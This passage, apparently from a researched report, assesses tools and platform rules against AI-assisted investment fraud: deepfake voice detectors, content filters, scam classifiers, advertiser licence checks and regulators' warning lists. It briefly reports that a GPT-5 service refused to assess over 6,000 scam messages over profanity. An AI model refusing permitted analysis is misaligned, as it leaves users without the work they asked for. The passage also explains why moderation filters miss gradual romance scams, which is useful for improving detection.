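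Vendors report far better results. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, which promotes one vendor's product, cites a leaderboard on which 13 detectors scored above 95% in October 2026. Vendors can update their products when new voice generators appear, whereas Sharma and Wang deliberately tested older detectors without retraining them. Detectors that score well on a public benchmark may still perform worse on real phone calls.

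Microsoft researchers had 80 people phone a call centre and play either genuine customers or fraudsters with synthetic voices (Delgado, Ramondetti et al., 2025, *On Deepfake Voice Detection*). Detectors trained on standard datasets did much worse on these calls than on laboratory recordings.

The researchers then added more varied training data, including fake speech sent through real phone calls. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine speech, their preferred detector caught 88% of fakes fed directly into the phone and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker. A model about one-ninetieth the size caught 89% of the directly fed fakes, so realistic training data mattered more than model size.

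Such a detector protects a bank from someone posing as a customer, but an investor who receives a call from a fake FINRA executive would need one on their own phone or network.

### Why content filters missed relationship scams

AI developers also offer filters that check text for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used ones (OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API and Meta's Llama Guard 3) on 250 romance-baiting conversations written by GPT-4.1, each covering seven days. Experts on these scams checked 40% of the conversations. The conversations covered the first contact and the building of trust, the stages before the fraudsters take any money.

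The filters correctly detected 0.0% of the conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0%, and Perspective flagged 1.6%, but all for the wrong reasons. For example, OpenAI's filter classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

The filters checked one message at a time, and each message in these conversations is harmless on its own, since friends also ask about each other's jobs, families and plans. Llama Guard 3 did much better on scams with obvious signs, flagging 97.6% of AI-written tax scams, which use urgent threats, and 75.6% of scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid. The OpenAI and Google filters caught none of these either, because their developers designed them mainly to find abusive language.

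A tool built to detect scams might do better than these filters. Gressel and colleagues suggest software that monitors a whole conversation for patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. But scammers move their targets to encrypted apps, where the platform can't read the messages, so the software would probably have to run on the target's phone for weeks.

### Tools that look for the fraud

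Classifiers built to detect scam messages also perform worst on friendly ones. The system in *Scam Shield* (2025), which combines the votes of several models, caught 73% of romance scam messages, a lower share than for other types. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) describes a test of five LLMs on scam texts that people had posted on Reddit. The models did poorly on romance and "wrong number" messages, which scam compounds use to start conversations. They also often flagged harmless messages as scams. The service running GPT-5 refused to assess 6,149 of the 175,430 scam messages for "inappropriate content" such as profanity.

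False alarms vary widely between models. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two commercial LLMs identified scams with 97% and 87% accuracy, but Google's Gemini wrongly flagged 351 of 1,426 harmless messages, about a quarter. The researchers conclude that reliable detection requires training on labelled scam messages.

The classifier in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) identifies the type of scam from customers' conversations with support staff. Its accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points when its input included one more turn after the first sign of a scam. This suggests that a support agent could make such a tool much more useful by asking one more question, though by then the customer may already have paid.

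Other tools judge websites. *ScamFerret* (2025) describes an LLM system that gathers information about a site and decides whether it is a scam. Across English-language shopping, technical support, cryptocurrency and investment sites, it caught 96.4% of scams and wrongly flagged 2.0% of legitimate sites. Some of its errors came from treating a lack of information about a site as a sign that it was legitimate. This is worrying for investment fraud because a new scam site may have no complaints yet.

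Fraudsters also use web addresses that resemble an institution's own, such as finra.eu. The closest published tests concern phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. *CLASP* (2025) found that some commercial scanners were almost always right when they flagged a site, but two of them caught only 24% and 34% of phishing sites. The paper's own LLM system caught 85%, but the published figures imply that the system also wrongly flagged about 18% of genuine sites.

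Software could also look for copied registration numbers. It would read the number on a website, find the firm in the official register, and check whether the web address, phone number and email address match. This would have exposed "wisewealth ai", whose phone numbers did not match the real firm's. No published test appears to have measured the accuracy of such a tool. Its accuracy would depend on how current the register was, because it would wrongly flag honest firms whose new phone numbers were not yet listed.

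### Warnings during a phone call

The South Korean phone company KT launched a service in January 2025 that analyses calls and warns customers about likely scams. After two months it reported 90.3% accuracy, according to Asia Business Daily. That figure covers 1,528 calls that the service had flagged and KT could verify, so about nine in ten of those warnings were right. It doesn't measure how many scam calls the service missed. KT said some legitimate billing calls had triggered warnings, but Commsrisk noted that the company was less specific about how often this happened.

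KT also estimated that the service had prevented losses of about 16 billion won. It appears to have taken the 392 flagged calls that came from numbers on a police blacklist or from people posing as police or prosecutors, and multiplied them by the average loss per case:

392 × 41 million won = 16.1 billion won

This assumes that every one of those people would have lost an average amount without the warning. Many would probably have hung up.

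In the first half of 2025, KT analysed 14.6 million calls and reported 91.6% accuracy, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection*. KT has since combined scam detection with synthetic-voice detection. A version launched in November 2026 analyses the caller's voice and manner of speaking as well as the content of the call, according to Edaily's *말투·목소리까지 분석해 보이스피싱 잡는다”…KT, AI 탐지 3.0 출시* (2026).

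Google offers a similar feature on its Pixel phones in 12 countries, including the US and UK, and is extending it to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the US, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. The phone analyzes the conversation itself, so Google does not receive it. Users have to turn the feature on, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, and those who do may already be the most cautious.

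Researchers often test call-warning systems on artificial conversations. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) used scripted English dialogues and synthetic speech, which lack the interruptions, noise and varied accents of real calls. It found that software could make useful predictions before a call ended, but did not measure how soon after the fraud began a warning would come. The paper recommends reviewing suspicious calls instead of blocking them automatically, because false alarms could cut off legitimate ones.

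### A worked example of the base-rate problem

A detection tool can do well in a test and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, because frauds are rare among the items it checks. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform carries a million advertisements, of which 1% are fraudulent, and that a tool catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 fraudulent advertisements and 19,800 legitimate ones.

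frauds flagged = 10,000 × 90% = 9,000

honest advertisements flagged = 990,000 × 2% = 19,800

share of flags that are right = 9,000 ÷ 28,800 = 31%

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is and how often the tool raises false alarms. The other assumptions stay the same throughout the table.

| Fraudulent share of advertisements | Honest ones wrongly flagged | Frauds flagged | Honest ones flagged | Flags that are right |
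|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 9,000 | 1,980 | 82% |
| 10% | 2% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |

ScamFerret's published results were close to the figures in the first row. If it performed as well on these advertisements as it did on websites, about a third of the advertisements it flagged would be fraudulent. A platform could raise that share by checking only a group in which fraud is more common, such as investment advertisements from new accounts.

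A tool whose flags are correct 31% of the time can still be useful if people review them. At two minutes each, reviewing the 28,800 flagged advertisements would take 960 hours, compared with more than 33,000 hours for all million. Automatic labels would be riskier, since a mistaken browser label in the Ontario trial seems to have cut investment in a legitimate post by about a third.

Looking for AI instead of fraud makes the problem of false alarms worse. Suppose fraudsters used AI in half of their 10,000 advertisements and honest firms used it in a fifth of their 990,000. A perfect AI detector would flag 5,000 fraudulent advertisements and 198,000 honest ones, so only about 2.5% of the advertisements it flagged would be fraudulent.

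In 2025 the fraud detection systems of Korea's five largest banks flagged 1.11 million transactions as possible phone scams, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). The banks took temporary measures against 157,000 of them and confirmed 8,760 as fraud, or 5.6% of the transactions they acted on and 0.8% of those they flagged. The true shares could be higher, because some of the other transactions may also have been fraudulent.

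KT's figure of nine correct warnings in ten looks far better, but it covers only the calls that KT could verify.

### Marks that show a message is genuine

Unlike detectors, which try to identify fakes, provenance marks let a publisher show that its own message is genuine. One example is Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching a digitally signed record of a file's origin and editing history. If someone changes the file, the signature no longer matches. A regulator could sign its videos and letters this way, and an investor's software could check the signatures.

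A missing mark is harder to interpret, because fraudsters can leave it off. Lin and colleagues warn that labelling schemes could make people wrongly trust unmarked content. A regulator's signature would therefore protect only people who knew the regulator signed everything and were suspicious of unsigned messages.

A valid signature shows who signed a file, but not whether the signer is honest. A sham adviser could sign its own videos, much as the Morocoin platforms cited real company registrations.

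Digital signatures might have helped with the false SEC announcement of January 2024. The hijackers got into the SEC's X account through a phone number, which would not have given them a signing key kept elsewhere. But traders would have had to check the signature before buying. File signatures also can't authenticate a phone call. Calling the regulator back on a published number works better for that.

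Liu and colleagues recommend watermarking, in which AI developers put a hidden signal in everything their generators produce. Fraudsters could avoid it by using a generator that adds no watermark.

### Checking the licence instead

Checking a claimed licence against the official register does not require knowing whether content is synthetic. If a company has no permission to sell investments, it makes no difference whether the video of its chief executive is real. Platforms also use face matching to look for famous people's faces in advertisements, which works whether or not the video is a deepfake.

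In Powdthavee's experiment, LLMs never endorsed a fraud in their first reply, but the description of one investment stated that no major regulator had registered the platform. A real fraudster would claim the opposite, and an LLM that believed the claim would lose an important clue, so someone still has to check the register.

A tool that checks only a firm's registration number would approve a clone firm that quotes a genuine one. The investor then has to ask the real firm whether the offer is theirs, using contact details from the regulator's website and not from a link the seller sent.

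Investors can also mistake a self-filed notice for a licence. Software could handle this better than people do, because it can check the type of record as well as the name. It would need only a list of the record types that permit a firm to deal with the public.

In a pump-and-dump, the investor would have to check both the broker and the person recommending the stock, whom they may know only as a "professor" in a WhatsApp group.

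## What platform controls have achieved

When a platform checks a seller's licence before running an advertisement, it protects everyone who would have seen the advertisement, not just one investor who looks up the licence.

The simplest way to test a platform control is to count fraudulent advertisements before and after it starts. The result depends partly on who counts, because platforms want to look effective and governments want their laws to look effective.

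### Google's licence check in the UK

Since September 2021, Google has required anyone advertising financial services to UK users to show that the FCA has authorised them or that they qualify for a limited exemption. Google announced the rule in *Further measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK*. It told an MP in a letter that authorised firms could also list the web domains of companies whose marketing they approve. Google can revoke a verification immediately if the advertiser gave false information, according to its *Financial Services Verification*.

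The rule did not at first cover advertisements for cryptocurrency or debt services (White, 2021, *Google introduces new checks to tackle scam financial ads from today*). Google extended it to debt services in December 2022 and began enforcing that change the following month.

The FCA says that Google achieved a near-100% initial reduction in financial scam advertisements. In *Volume 3* of its 2026 consultation on scam advertising, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, cites this as strong evidence that licence checks work. It is the largest reported effect of a platform control, and it comes from a regulator rather than the platform. But the figure does not show whether the initial reduction lasted, and Ofcom does not give the number of advertisements behind it.

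Some of the fraudsters probably moved to other platforms. In April 2025, Meta staff who had reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their trade concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Reported losses to investment fraud in the UK also kept growing. They might have grown faster without Google's rule, but the near-total fall on Google did not bring a similar fall in total losses.

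### Meta's voluntary check in the UK

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, promised in 2022 to accept UK financial advertisements only from firms authorised by the FCA. When the FCA tested that promise in one week of November 2025, it found 1,052 advertisements from unauthorised firms on Meta's platforms, according to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026).

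The FCA had already reported to Meta the advertisers behind 56% of the 1,052 illegal advertisements found in its first check. If Meta had blocked those advertisers, about 590 of the advertisements would not have run. A second check in December again found that a few repeat offenders had placed most of the illegal advertisements.

The FCA looked only at currency trading and contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements. Some of the advertisers may have been selling real products without permission, so the figure measures illegal advertising rather than fraud. No equivalent count exists from before 2022, so the promise may have reduced illegal advertisements without coming close to eliminating them.

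Reset Tech, a digital rights group, looked for advertisements that mentioned Barclays, HSBC or Revolut over two weeks in July and August. It found 2,913 and judged 51.1% of them likely scams because they had at least three warning signs, such as impossible returns or fake endorsements. Meta called the criteria subjective and said that the suspected scams had reached far fewer people than legitimate advertisements. Reuters could not verify the group's findings.

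Meta's UK check seems to depend heavily on what advertisers declare, and a fraudster is unlikely to declare that an advertisement is for financial services. A Reuters reporter created a Facebook advertisement that promised returns of 10% a week and left the box for financial services unticked. Meta approved it in Britain without further questions. In Australia, Meta blocked the same advertisement and asked for proof of a licence. The test covered only one advertisement in each country, but Meta confirmed that it had improved its process in Australia, so it could detect an undeclared financial advertisement there.

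### Taiwan, Singapore and Australia

Taiwan has gone furthest in forcing platforms to check advertisers. In 2023 it passed a law requiring them to verify advertisers of financial products. Dissatisfied with Meta's response, it demanded in 2024 that platforms verify every advertiser. Meta staff wrote that each unverified scam advertisement would cost the company $180,000, and calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan. Meta then complied. This account comes from internal documents that Reuters obtained and reported on in December 2025, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025).

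Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that over the past year, stricter regulation had cut the rate of investment scam advertisements by 96% and of impersonation by 94%. In Meta's own tests in places with mandatory verification, including Taiwan and Singapore, scam advertisements immediately fell by up to 29%.

Both figures could be right. The ministry measured investment scams over a year, while Meta measured the immediate effect on scams of all kinds. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platform and opened a website where the public could report them, so the 96% covers several measures. Ofcom cautions that the ministry gave no definitions or baseline, and that part of the drop may reflect changes in how people detected or reported the advertisements.

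An identity check is also weaker than a check for a licence to sell investments, because a fraudster can supply a real person's documents or register a company, as the Morocoin operators did. Before the 2024 rules took full effect, unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that refers to total volume, advertisers who had given Meta an identity produced a third of it.

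The evidence on verification in Singapore comes mostly from Meta and from a reporter who tried to buy scam advertisements. According to Taipei Times (2025), the reporter gained access to several advertising accounts through resellers, but found that Taiwan and Singapore were off limits because they require verification, and chose the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil instead.

Neither Reuters nor Ofcom gives the number of fraudulent advertisements in Australia before and after Meta introduced its checks. Ofcom illustrates the checks' effect with a single advertisement that Meta blocked.

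| Platform and place | What the platform checks | Reported result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, UK | FCA authorisation or an exemption | Near-100% initial fall in financial scam advertisements | FCA |
| Meta, UK | FCA authorisation, under a voluntary policy | 1,052 illegal advertisements in one week; no earlier count | FCA |
| Meta, Taiwan | Identity of every advertiser; licences for finance | 96% fall in investment scam advertisements | Taiwanese government |
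| Meta, Taiwan and Singapore | Identity of advertisers | Immediate fall of up to 29% in scam advertisements | Meta |
| Meta, Australia | Financial services licence | One undeclared test advertisement blocked | Reuters |

### How scam advertisements moved abroad

When Meta stopped unverified advertisers from reaching people in Taiwan, its system automatically spent more of their budgets in the other countries they had targeted. Meta staff noted in March 2025 that the harm to consumers would move with the revenue.

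A fall in one country can therefore exaggerate the benefit to the world. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in Taiwan saw 1,000 scam advertisements a day before verification. A 29% fall removes 290 of those views. If Meta's system shows 80% of them to people elsewhere, the worldwide reduction is much smaller:

net reduction = 290 − (290 × 80%) = 58 views

Meta did not publish the share that moved, so the real net reduction could be higher or lower. Its staff concluded that verification would only relocate fraudsters unless Meta enforced it globally. The reporter's experience fits that conclusion, since a buyer who couldn't reach users in Singapore or Taiwan could still choose several larger markets.

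When the rule moves scams abroad, each country still has a reason to adopt it, because any country without it may receive advertisements blocked elsewhere. Meta's staff expected regulators in those countries to respond with their own crackdowns.

### Why Meta resisted universal verification

The same documents help explain why Meta did not verify everyone. Its staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion and could lose the company up to 4.8% of its revenue, which was $164.5 billion in 2024. They thought Meta could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks.

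highest estimated cost = $2 billion + (4.8% × $164.5 billion) = $9.9 billion

Another internal document put the likely penalties for scam advertisements at up to $1 billion, so paying the fines would be much cheaper than verifying every advertiser. Staff also estimated that making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost as much as $9.3 billion, close to the highest estimate for verifying advertisers worldwide. Liability on that scale could give Meta a financial reason to verify advertisers, as the threat of fines did in Taiwan.

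In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. These figures come from a November 2025 report by Jeff Horwitz, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

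Meta banned advertisers only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold more for advertisements, hoping to make scams less profitable. If these estimates were accurate, a group of 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudsters would include about 90 fraudsters and ten honest businesses, and Meta would ban none of them. The threshold protects honest advertisers from wrongful bans but leaves users exposed to more fraud. Meta could instead have asked all 100 to verify their identities.

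Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view", and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. He denied that company policy was to act only when forced. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools. According to Meta, verified advertisers supplied 70% of its advertising revenue in 2025, up from 55% at the end of 2024.

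### What happened when Meta relaxed its enforcement in China

Meta's advertising business in China gives unusually good evidence on enforcement because the company first tightened its controls and then relaxed them. In 2024 about 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and again let new Chinese advertising agencies onto its platforms. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

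The rise after Meta relaxed the controls makes it less likely that the earlier fall was a coincidence. The measure covers all banned advertising, so investment fraud alone could have changed differently. Meta says it always intended the team to be temporary and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

### Why removals and user reports are weak measures

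Platforms usually report their progress as numbers of removals. In December 2026 Meta said that in the previous year it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Those totals would rise whether Meta got better at finding fraud or fraudsters posted more of it. They also can't be compared with the 15 billion scam advertisements that users saw each day, since thousands of people can see one advertisement before Meta removes it.

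Meta has also reported a 58% fall in user reports of scam advertisements over 18 months. The fall could reflect fewer scams or users giving up on reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

Outside counts of scam advertisements have problems too, because many depend on Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. In 2024 Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams in the database. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements that came up, until they were finding fewer than 100 a week. This removed real scams from the platform, as Meta says, but it also made the results of those searches look better than the rest of the platform.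 A regulator who wants a fair count needs a random sample of all advertisements on the platform.

### Matching the faces of celebrities and officials

Licence checks do not stop fraudsters who disguise an advertisement as something other than a financial promotion, such as a news report about a celebrity's wealth. Face matching can help. The software compares a face in a suspicious advertisement with known pictures of a public figure, and the platform then decides whether the advertisement uses that person's image to deceive people.

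In September 2025 the Singapore police ordered Meta to use measures such as facial recognition against scams that impersonated senior officials on Facebook. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply. Carrier Management reported that the government has since said that it would broaden its requirements, and that some of them make facial recognition mandatory to prevent the impersonation of public figures. Neither Singapore nor Meta appears to have published a count that isolates the effect of facial recognition.

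The method suits deepfakes of people like Cathie Wood or Martin Lewis, whose pictures a platform can easily obtain. It is less useful against the invented "professors" of investment clubs, who may have AI-generated faces that match nobody. It also misses clone firms that copy only a company's name and registration number, and forged FCA letters with no photograph.

A platform's rules may allow an account even when the platform recognises it as an impostor's. In April 2025 Meta staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister. According to an internal document, Meta's policies at the time would not flag the account. Meta said it had removed the advertisements for other reasons. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams in 2024, Meta's staff found only 23% broke the letter of its policies. The examples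 Meta did not act on included job advertisements from people falsely claiming to represent big technology companies.

### Removing chat accounts

WhatsApp encrypts its chats, so Meta detects scams mainly through users' reports and patterns such as one account adding hundreds of strangers to groups. Removing a fake investment club's accounts can cut it off from its members, but this only helps if Meta does it before they move to another app or pay.

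Scammers also prepare for removals. OpenAI caught a Cambodian operation writing excuses for its banned WhatsApp groups, so the operation evidently expected to keep their members. No published study appears to have tracked how many members such groups lose after a ban, or whether members of banned groups lose less money than members of groups that stay online.

A Canadian case shows how much harm one account can do before a platform removes it. Fraudsters took over the Facebook account of an air force recruiter, posted a fake employment badge with her face on it, and claimed that she was "crypto currency certified". She reported the account at once, and she estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month later, a former army officer who had worked with her told her he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues also lost money before Meta took the account offline.

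The fraudsters used an invented qualification, but the victim said he had trusted the recruiter's reputation. Faster responses to reports might have stopped the fraud. Verifying the identity of new advertisers would not have, because the account was genuine and the posts weren't paid advertisements.

### Vetting apps

Apple and Google review apps before offering them in their stores, which may lead investors to assume that someone has checked the company behind an app. The OPCOPRO app passed both reviews. Its content came from the fraudsters' own server, so they may have shown reviewers a harmless page and replaced it later.

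Examining the code more closely would not solve this problem. App stores could instead require the developer of a trading app to hold a licence to deal with the public in each country where the app is offered, much as Google does for financial advertisements. They would have to reject self-filed records as proof of a licence. Without counts of fraudulent trading apps before and after a rule change, no one can tell how much app-store vetting reduces fraud.

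### What the law requires

By December 2026 several governments had passed laws that push platforms to act, but the most specific duties had often not yet taken effect.

| Law | What platforms must do | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, users' posts | Tackle illegal content, including fraud | In force since March 2025 | £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater |
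| UK Online Safety Act, paid advertisements | Prevent and remove fraudulent advertisements | Not in force; final code due by mid-2027 | Same |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks, including scam advertisements | In force; preliminary finding against Meta | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU payment-services reform | Check financial advertisers; repay banks in some cases | Agreed, but not yet applicable | Liability for some refunds |
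| Singapore's directions to Meta | Act against impersonation scams | In force | S$1 million |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Verify financial advertisers and look for scams | Passed in 2025; starts industry by industry | A$50 million |

Britain's delay matters most for advertising fraud, because only the duty on paid advertisements would cover the 1,052 illegal promotions the FCA found. Until that duty takes effect, Ofcom cannot act against a platform for running them, and the FCA can pursue only the advertisers, many of whom are abroad. Ofcom attributes the delay partly to a legal challenge against the government. Meta is also fighting Ofcom in court to reduce the proposed fines, according to Which?'s *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines*.

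Ofcom's draft code, which it announced in July 2026 (Ofcom (2026)), includes the most detailed public design for a licence check. It is aimed partly at clone firms. The platform would:

1. collect the advertiser's name, FCA reference number, website, phone number and email address;
2. compare them with the FCA's register and search the FCA's warning list;
3. send a code to an email address at a domain that matches the registered firm's;
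4. allow the advertisement only if the advertiser can enter the code.

The third step is important because a clone firm can't normally read the real firm's email. "wisewealth ai" would have failed this step unless its operators had also broken into Wise Wealth Management's mailbox.

Ofcom estimates that connecting a platform to the register would have a one-off cost of about £22,800 to £45,600, and that sending codes to 1,000 new financial advertisers would cost less than £100 a year. Finding undeclared financial advertisements among millions of others is harder than checking declared ones, and Ofcom thinks that platforms will need automated tools to do it. The draft would also require platforms that offer AI tools for making advertisements to test whether fraudsters could misuse them. No major platform currently has all the proposed measures in place, according to Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising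 Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026).

The European Commission announced on 3 December 2026 that Meta appeared to have broken the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed tactics such as AI-generated or manipulated content showing public figures who supposedly profited from an investment. The Commission suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. A fine of 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was more than $200 billion, could exceed $12 billion. Meta firmly rejected the findings and can still contest them.

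Under the EU payment-services reform that negotiators agreed on in November 2025, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and doesn't remove it would have to compensate banks that have refunded the victims. Financial advertisers would also have to show the largest platforms that they are authorised. The reform has a transition period, so it has no results yet.

Australia's law binds an industry only after the government has designated that industry, although Ofcom and Reuters describe Meta as already subject to the law's duties. Meta may have improved its Australian checks partly in anticipation of those duties.

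Voluntary agreements make it easier for platforms to avoid verifying advertisers. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that Hong Kong had dropped rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. Hong Kong adopted an anti-scam charter that Meta staff had helped to draft, and the lobbyist said it required nothing new of the company. Hong Kong's financial regulators said they had no power to impose verification themselves.

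### Who should pay for the losses

Since October 2024, payment companies in Britain have had to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. In this type of fraud, victims send the money themselves after being deceived about where it is going. A platform that carried the fraudulent advertisement pays nothing towards the refund and may keep the advertiser's fee.

Banks and consumer groups argue that this gives platforms too little reason to stop fraud. Revolut says Meta's platforms are the biggest source of authorised fraud reported to it. A UK regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. Banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but consumer advocates without that interest reach a similar conclusion. Martin Lewis told Reuters that scams are a financial problem and that platforms will invest enough to stop them only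 when it is worth their while. Agustín Reyna of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, wants regulators to investigate other large platforms as well as Meta.

Campaigners sometimes overstate the evidence. The US nonprofit Check My Ads, which wants platforms to verify advertisers' identities as banks verify their customers', says Meta profits by up to $16 billion a year from scam advertisements (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026). That figure was projected revenue, not profit, and included advertisements for banned goods.

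Platforms reply that criminals commit the fraud and will get around any single control. Meta also says that financial advertisers are responsible for complying with the law. The platforms are partly right about controls, since fraudsters can hijack the account of a verified business. Ofcom accepts that its proposed checks could encourage this, and wants platforms to strengthen account security at the same time. It also acknowledges that some small businesses might fail the checks, for example because they lack a company email address, and proposes a right of appeal.

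If platforms were liable for every loss, they might reject any small or new financial firm to avoid claims. The EU's approach reduces that risk because a platform pays only if it knew about the fraud and left it up. The FCA's findings suggest that even this limited duty could matter, since more than half of the illegal advertisements it counted came from advertisers it had already reported to Meta. However, knowing about an advertiser may not legally count as knowing about each new advertisement.

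Tying platforms' liability to bank refunds would leave some victims out. People who buy manipulated shares through a real broker haven't sent money to a fraudster, so their bank may have nothing to refund and the platform nothing to repay. They would have to sue to recover their losses. In September 2026, three users who say they lost money to fraudulent crypto schemes sued Meta over the advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). The US Virgin Islands has also sued Meta over scams, and Meta disputes the case.

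### Which control has the best evidence

Checking financial advertisers' licences has the best evidence of any platform control. Google's rule in Britain and Taiwan's law were each followed by large reported falls in scam advertisements. Meta had financial reasons to resist verification, but its own tests also found a fall, though a smaller one. The check seems to work best when platforms look for undeclared financial advertisements and face penalties larger than the revenue they lose by checking. Face matching, account removal and app vetting may also help, but they lack comparable before-and-after counts.

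The figures on verification don't measure how much money it saved investors. A fraudster who loses access to Google may still recruit through Facebook, a text message or a hijacked account. The counts also don't separate deepfakes from ordinary advertisements, so they can't show whether verification works better or worse against fraudsters who use AI.

Google's latest expansion could provide better evidence. In June 2026 it extended mandatory verification of financial advertisers to 24 more European countries, bringing the total to 42, according to PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code* (2026). Researchers could compare random samples of ads from before and after June, both in those countries and in similar ones without the rule. They would also need to sample other platforms, to see whether fraudsters moved there, and ask victims which platform they had first used. Google and Meta would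 have to supply the earlier ads, including those they have since deleted.

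## What warnings, takedowns and prosecutions have achieved

Regulators and the police have to deal with the frauds that get past platforms' checks. They can warn the public, have websites removed, write to likely victims, freeze money and prosecute. In their annual reports, they mostly count these actions. A regulator that issues twice as many warnings has done more work, but investors may have lost just as much money. Judging the result requires knowing how much money people kept or got back, and whether the scheme stopped.

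### Warning lists

The FCA issued 2,329 warnings about unauthorised or potentially fraudulent firms in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. According to its *Information on crypto-related alerts* (2026), 1,528 of them concerned cryptocurrency. In early December 2026, EconoTimes' *U.K. FCA Issues 36 Warnings on Unauthorized and Clone Firms* reported another 36 warnings in seven days.

UK reports of investment fraud rose by 31% in 2025, so warnings did not keep pace. Reports might have risen even faster without them.

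The best evidence of how a warning changes investors' behaviour still comes from German trading records, where about 25% fewer bank customers bought a manipulated stock after the regulator warned about it. A fake trading platform can change its name between victims more easily than a listed company can. The operators in the SEC's November 2026 case allegedly used four pairs of advisers and platforms in under two years.

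Data from April 2026 show that being on the FCA's Warning List may do little to hinder a fraudster. The FCA and 16 other regulators held a week of action against "finfluencers", people who promote investments on social media, often without permission. The FCA asked platforms to remove 120 accounts. It had found 1,267 illegal financial advertisements on Meta's services, which had reached at least 2.3 million UK accounts. Firms or people already on the Warning List had placed 66% of these advertisements.

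Being on the list had therefore not stopped the advertisers behind roughly 840 of the advertisements. An investor who checked only the list would have found nothing about the advertisers behind the other third. The FCA picked accounts it already suspected, so the proportions may differ for illegal advertising in general.

Fraudsters can also move to a country where no regulator has named them yet. In 2025 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of national regulators, launched I-SCAN, a searchable database of its members' warnings. As with a national list, a firm appears on I-SCAN only after a regulator has noticed it. IOSCO does not appear to have published an estimate of the losses the database has prevented.

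### Firm Checker and the decoy problem

The FCA announced the launch of Firm Checker in December 2025, alongside a survey-based estimate that about 800,000 UK adults had experienced an investment or pension fraud in the year to May 2024. It designed the tool for the public and tested it with consumers. Firm Checker also displays names from the Warning List. The Financial Services Register remains the full record.

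In July 2026 the FCA estimated that people had used the tool more than 1.9 million times. It also said that after an advertising campaign, warning messages had "helped protect" an average of 694 consumers a week, 49% more than before. The FCA gave no method for this figure in its announcement. It may count people who looked up a firm and saw a warning, some of whom would have walked away anyway and some of whom may have paid despite the warning. Even if all of them would otherwise have lost money, the tool would have prevented only a small share of the fraud:

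694 × 52 = about 36,000 people a year

36,000 ÷ 800,000 = 4.5%

The July announcement also dates the tool to January 2025, 11 months before the launch announcement. An early version may already have been running then, so it is unclear whether the 1.9 million uses cover about seven months or about 18.

In Jones (2025), *FCA launches new Firm Checker tool to tackle financial fraud*, Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud detection software, argues that fraudsters can exploit the checker by directing victims to a registered firm as proof and then diverting them to a different entity to invest. He concludes that no search tool will meaningfully reduce fraud. Lisa Mckinnon-Lower, a lawyer who advises fraud victims, is more positive about the tool but worries that cloned firms could give its users a false sense of security.

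The FCA advises people to compare contact details, which works against a clone that uses its own phone number. The advice is less useful if the victim checks a genuine firm, gets a correct result, and is later told to pay through a "partner" platform. The victim would have to search again for whoever is receiving the money, and by then they may trust the person giving the instructions.

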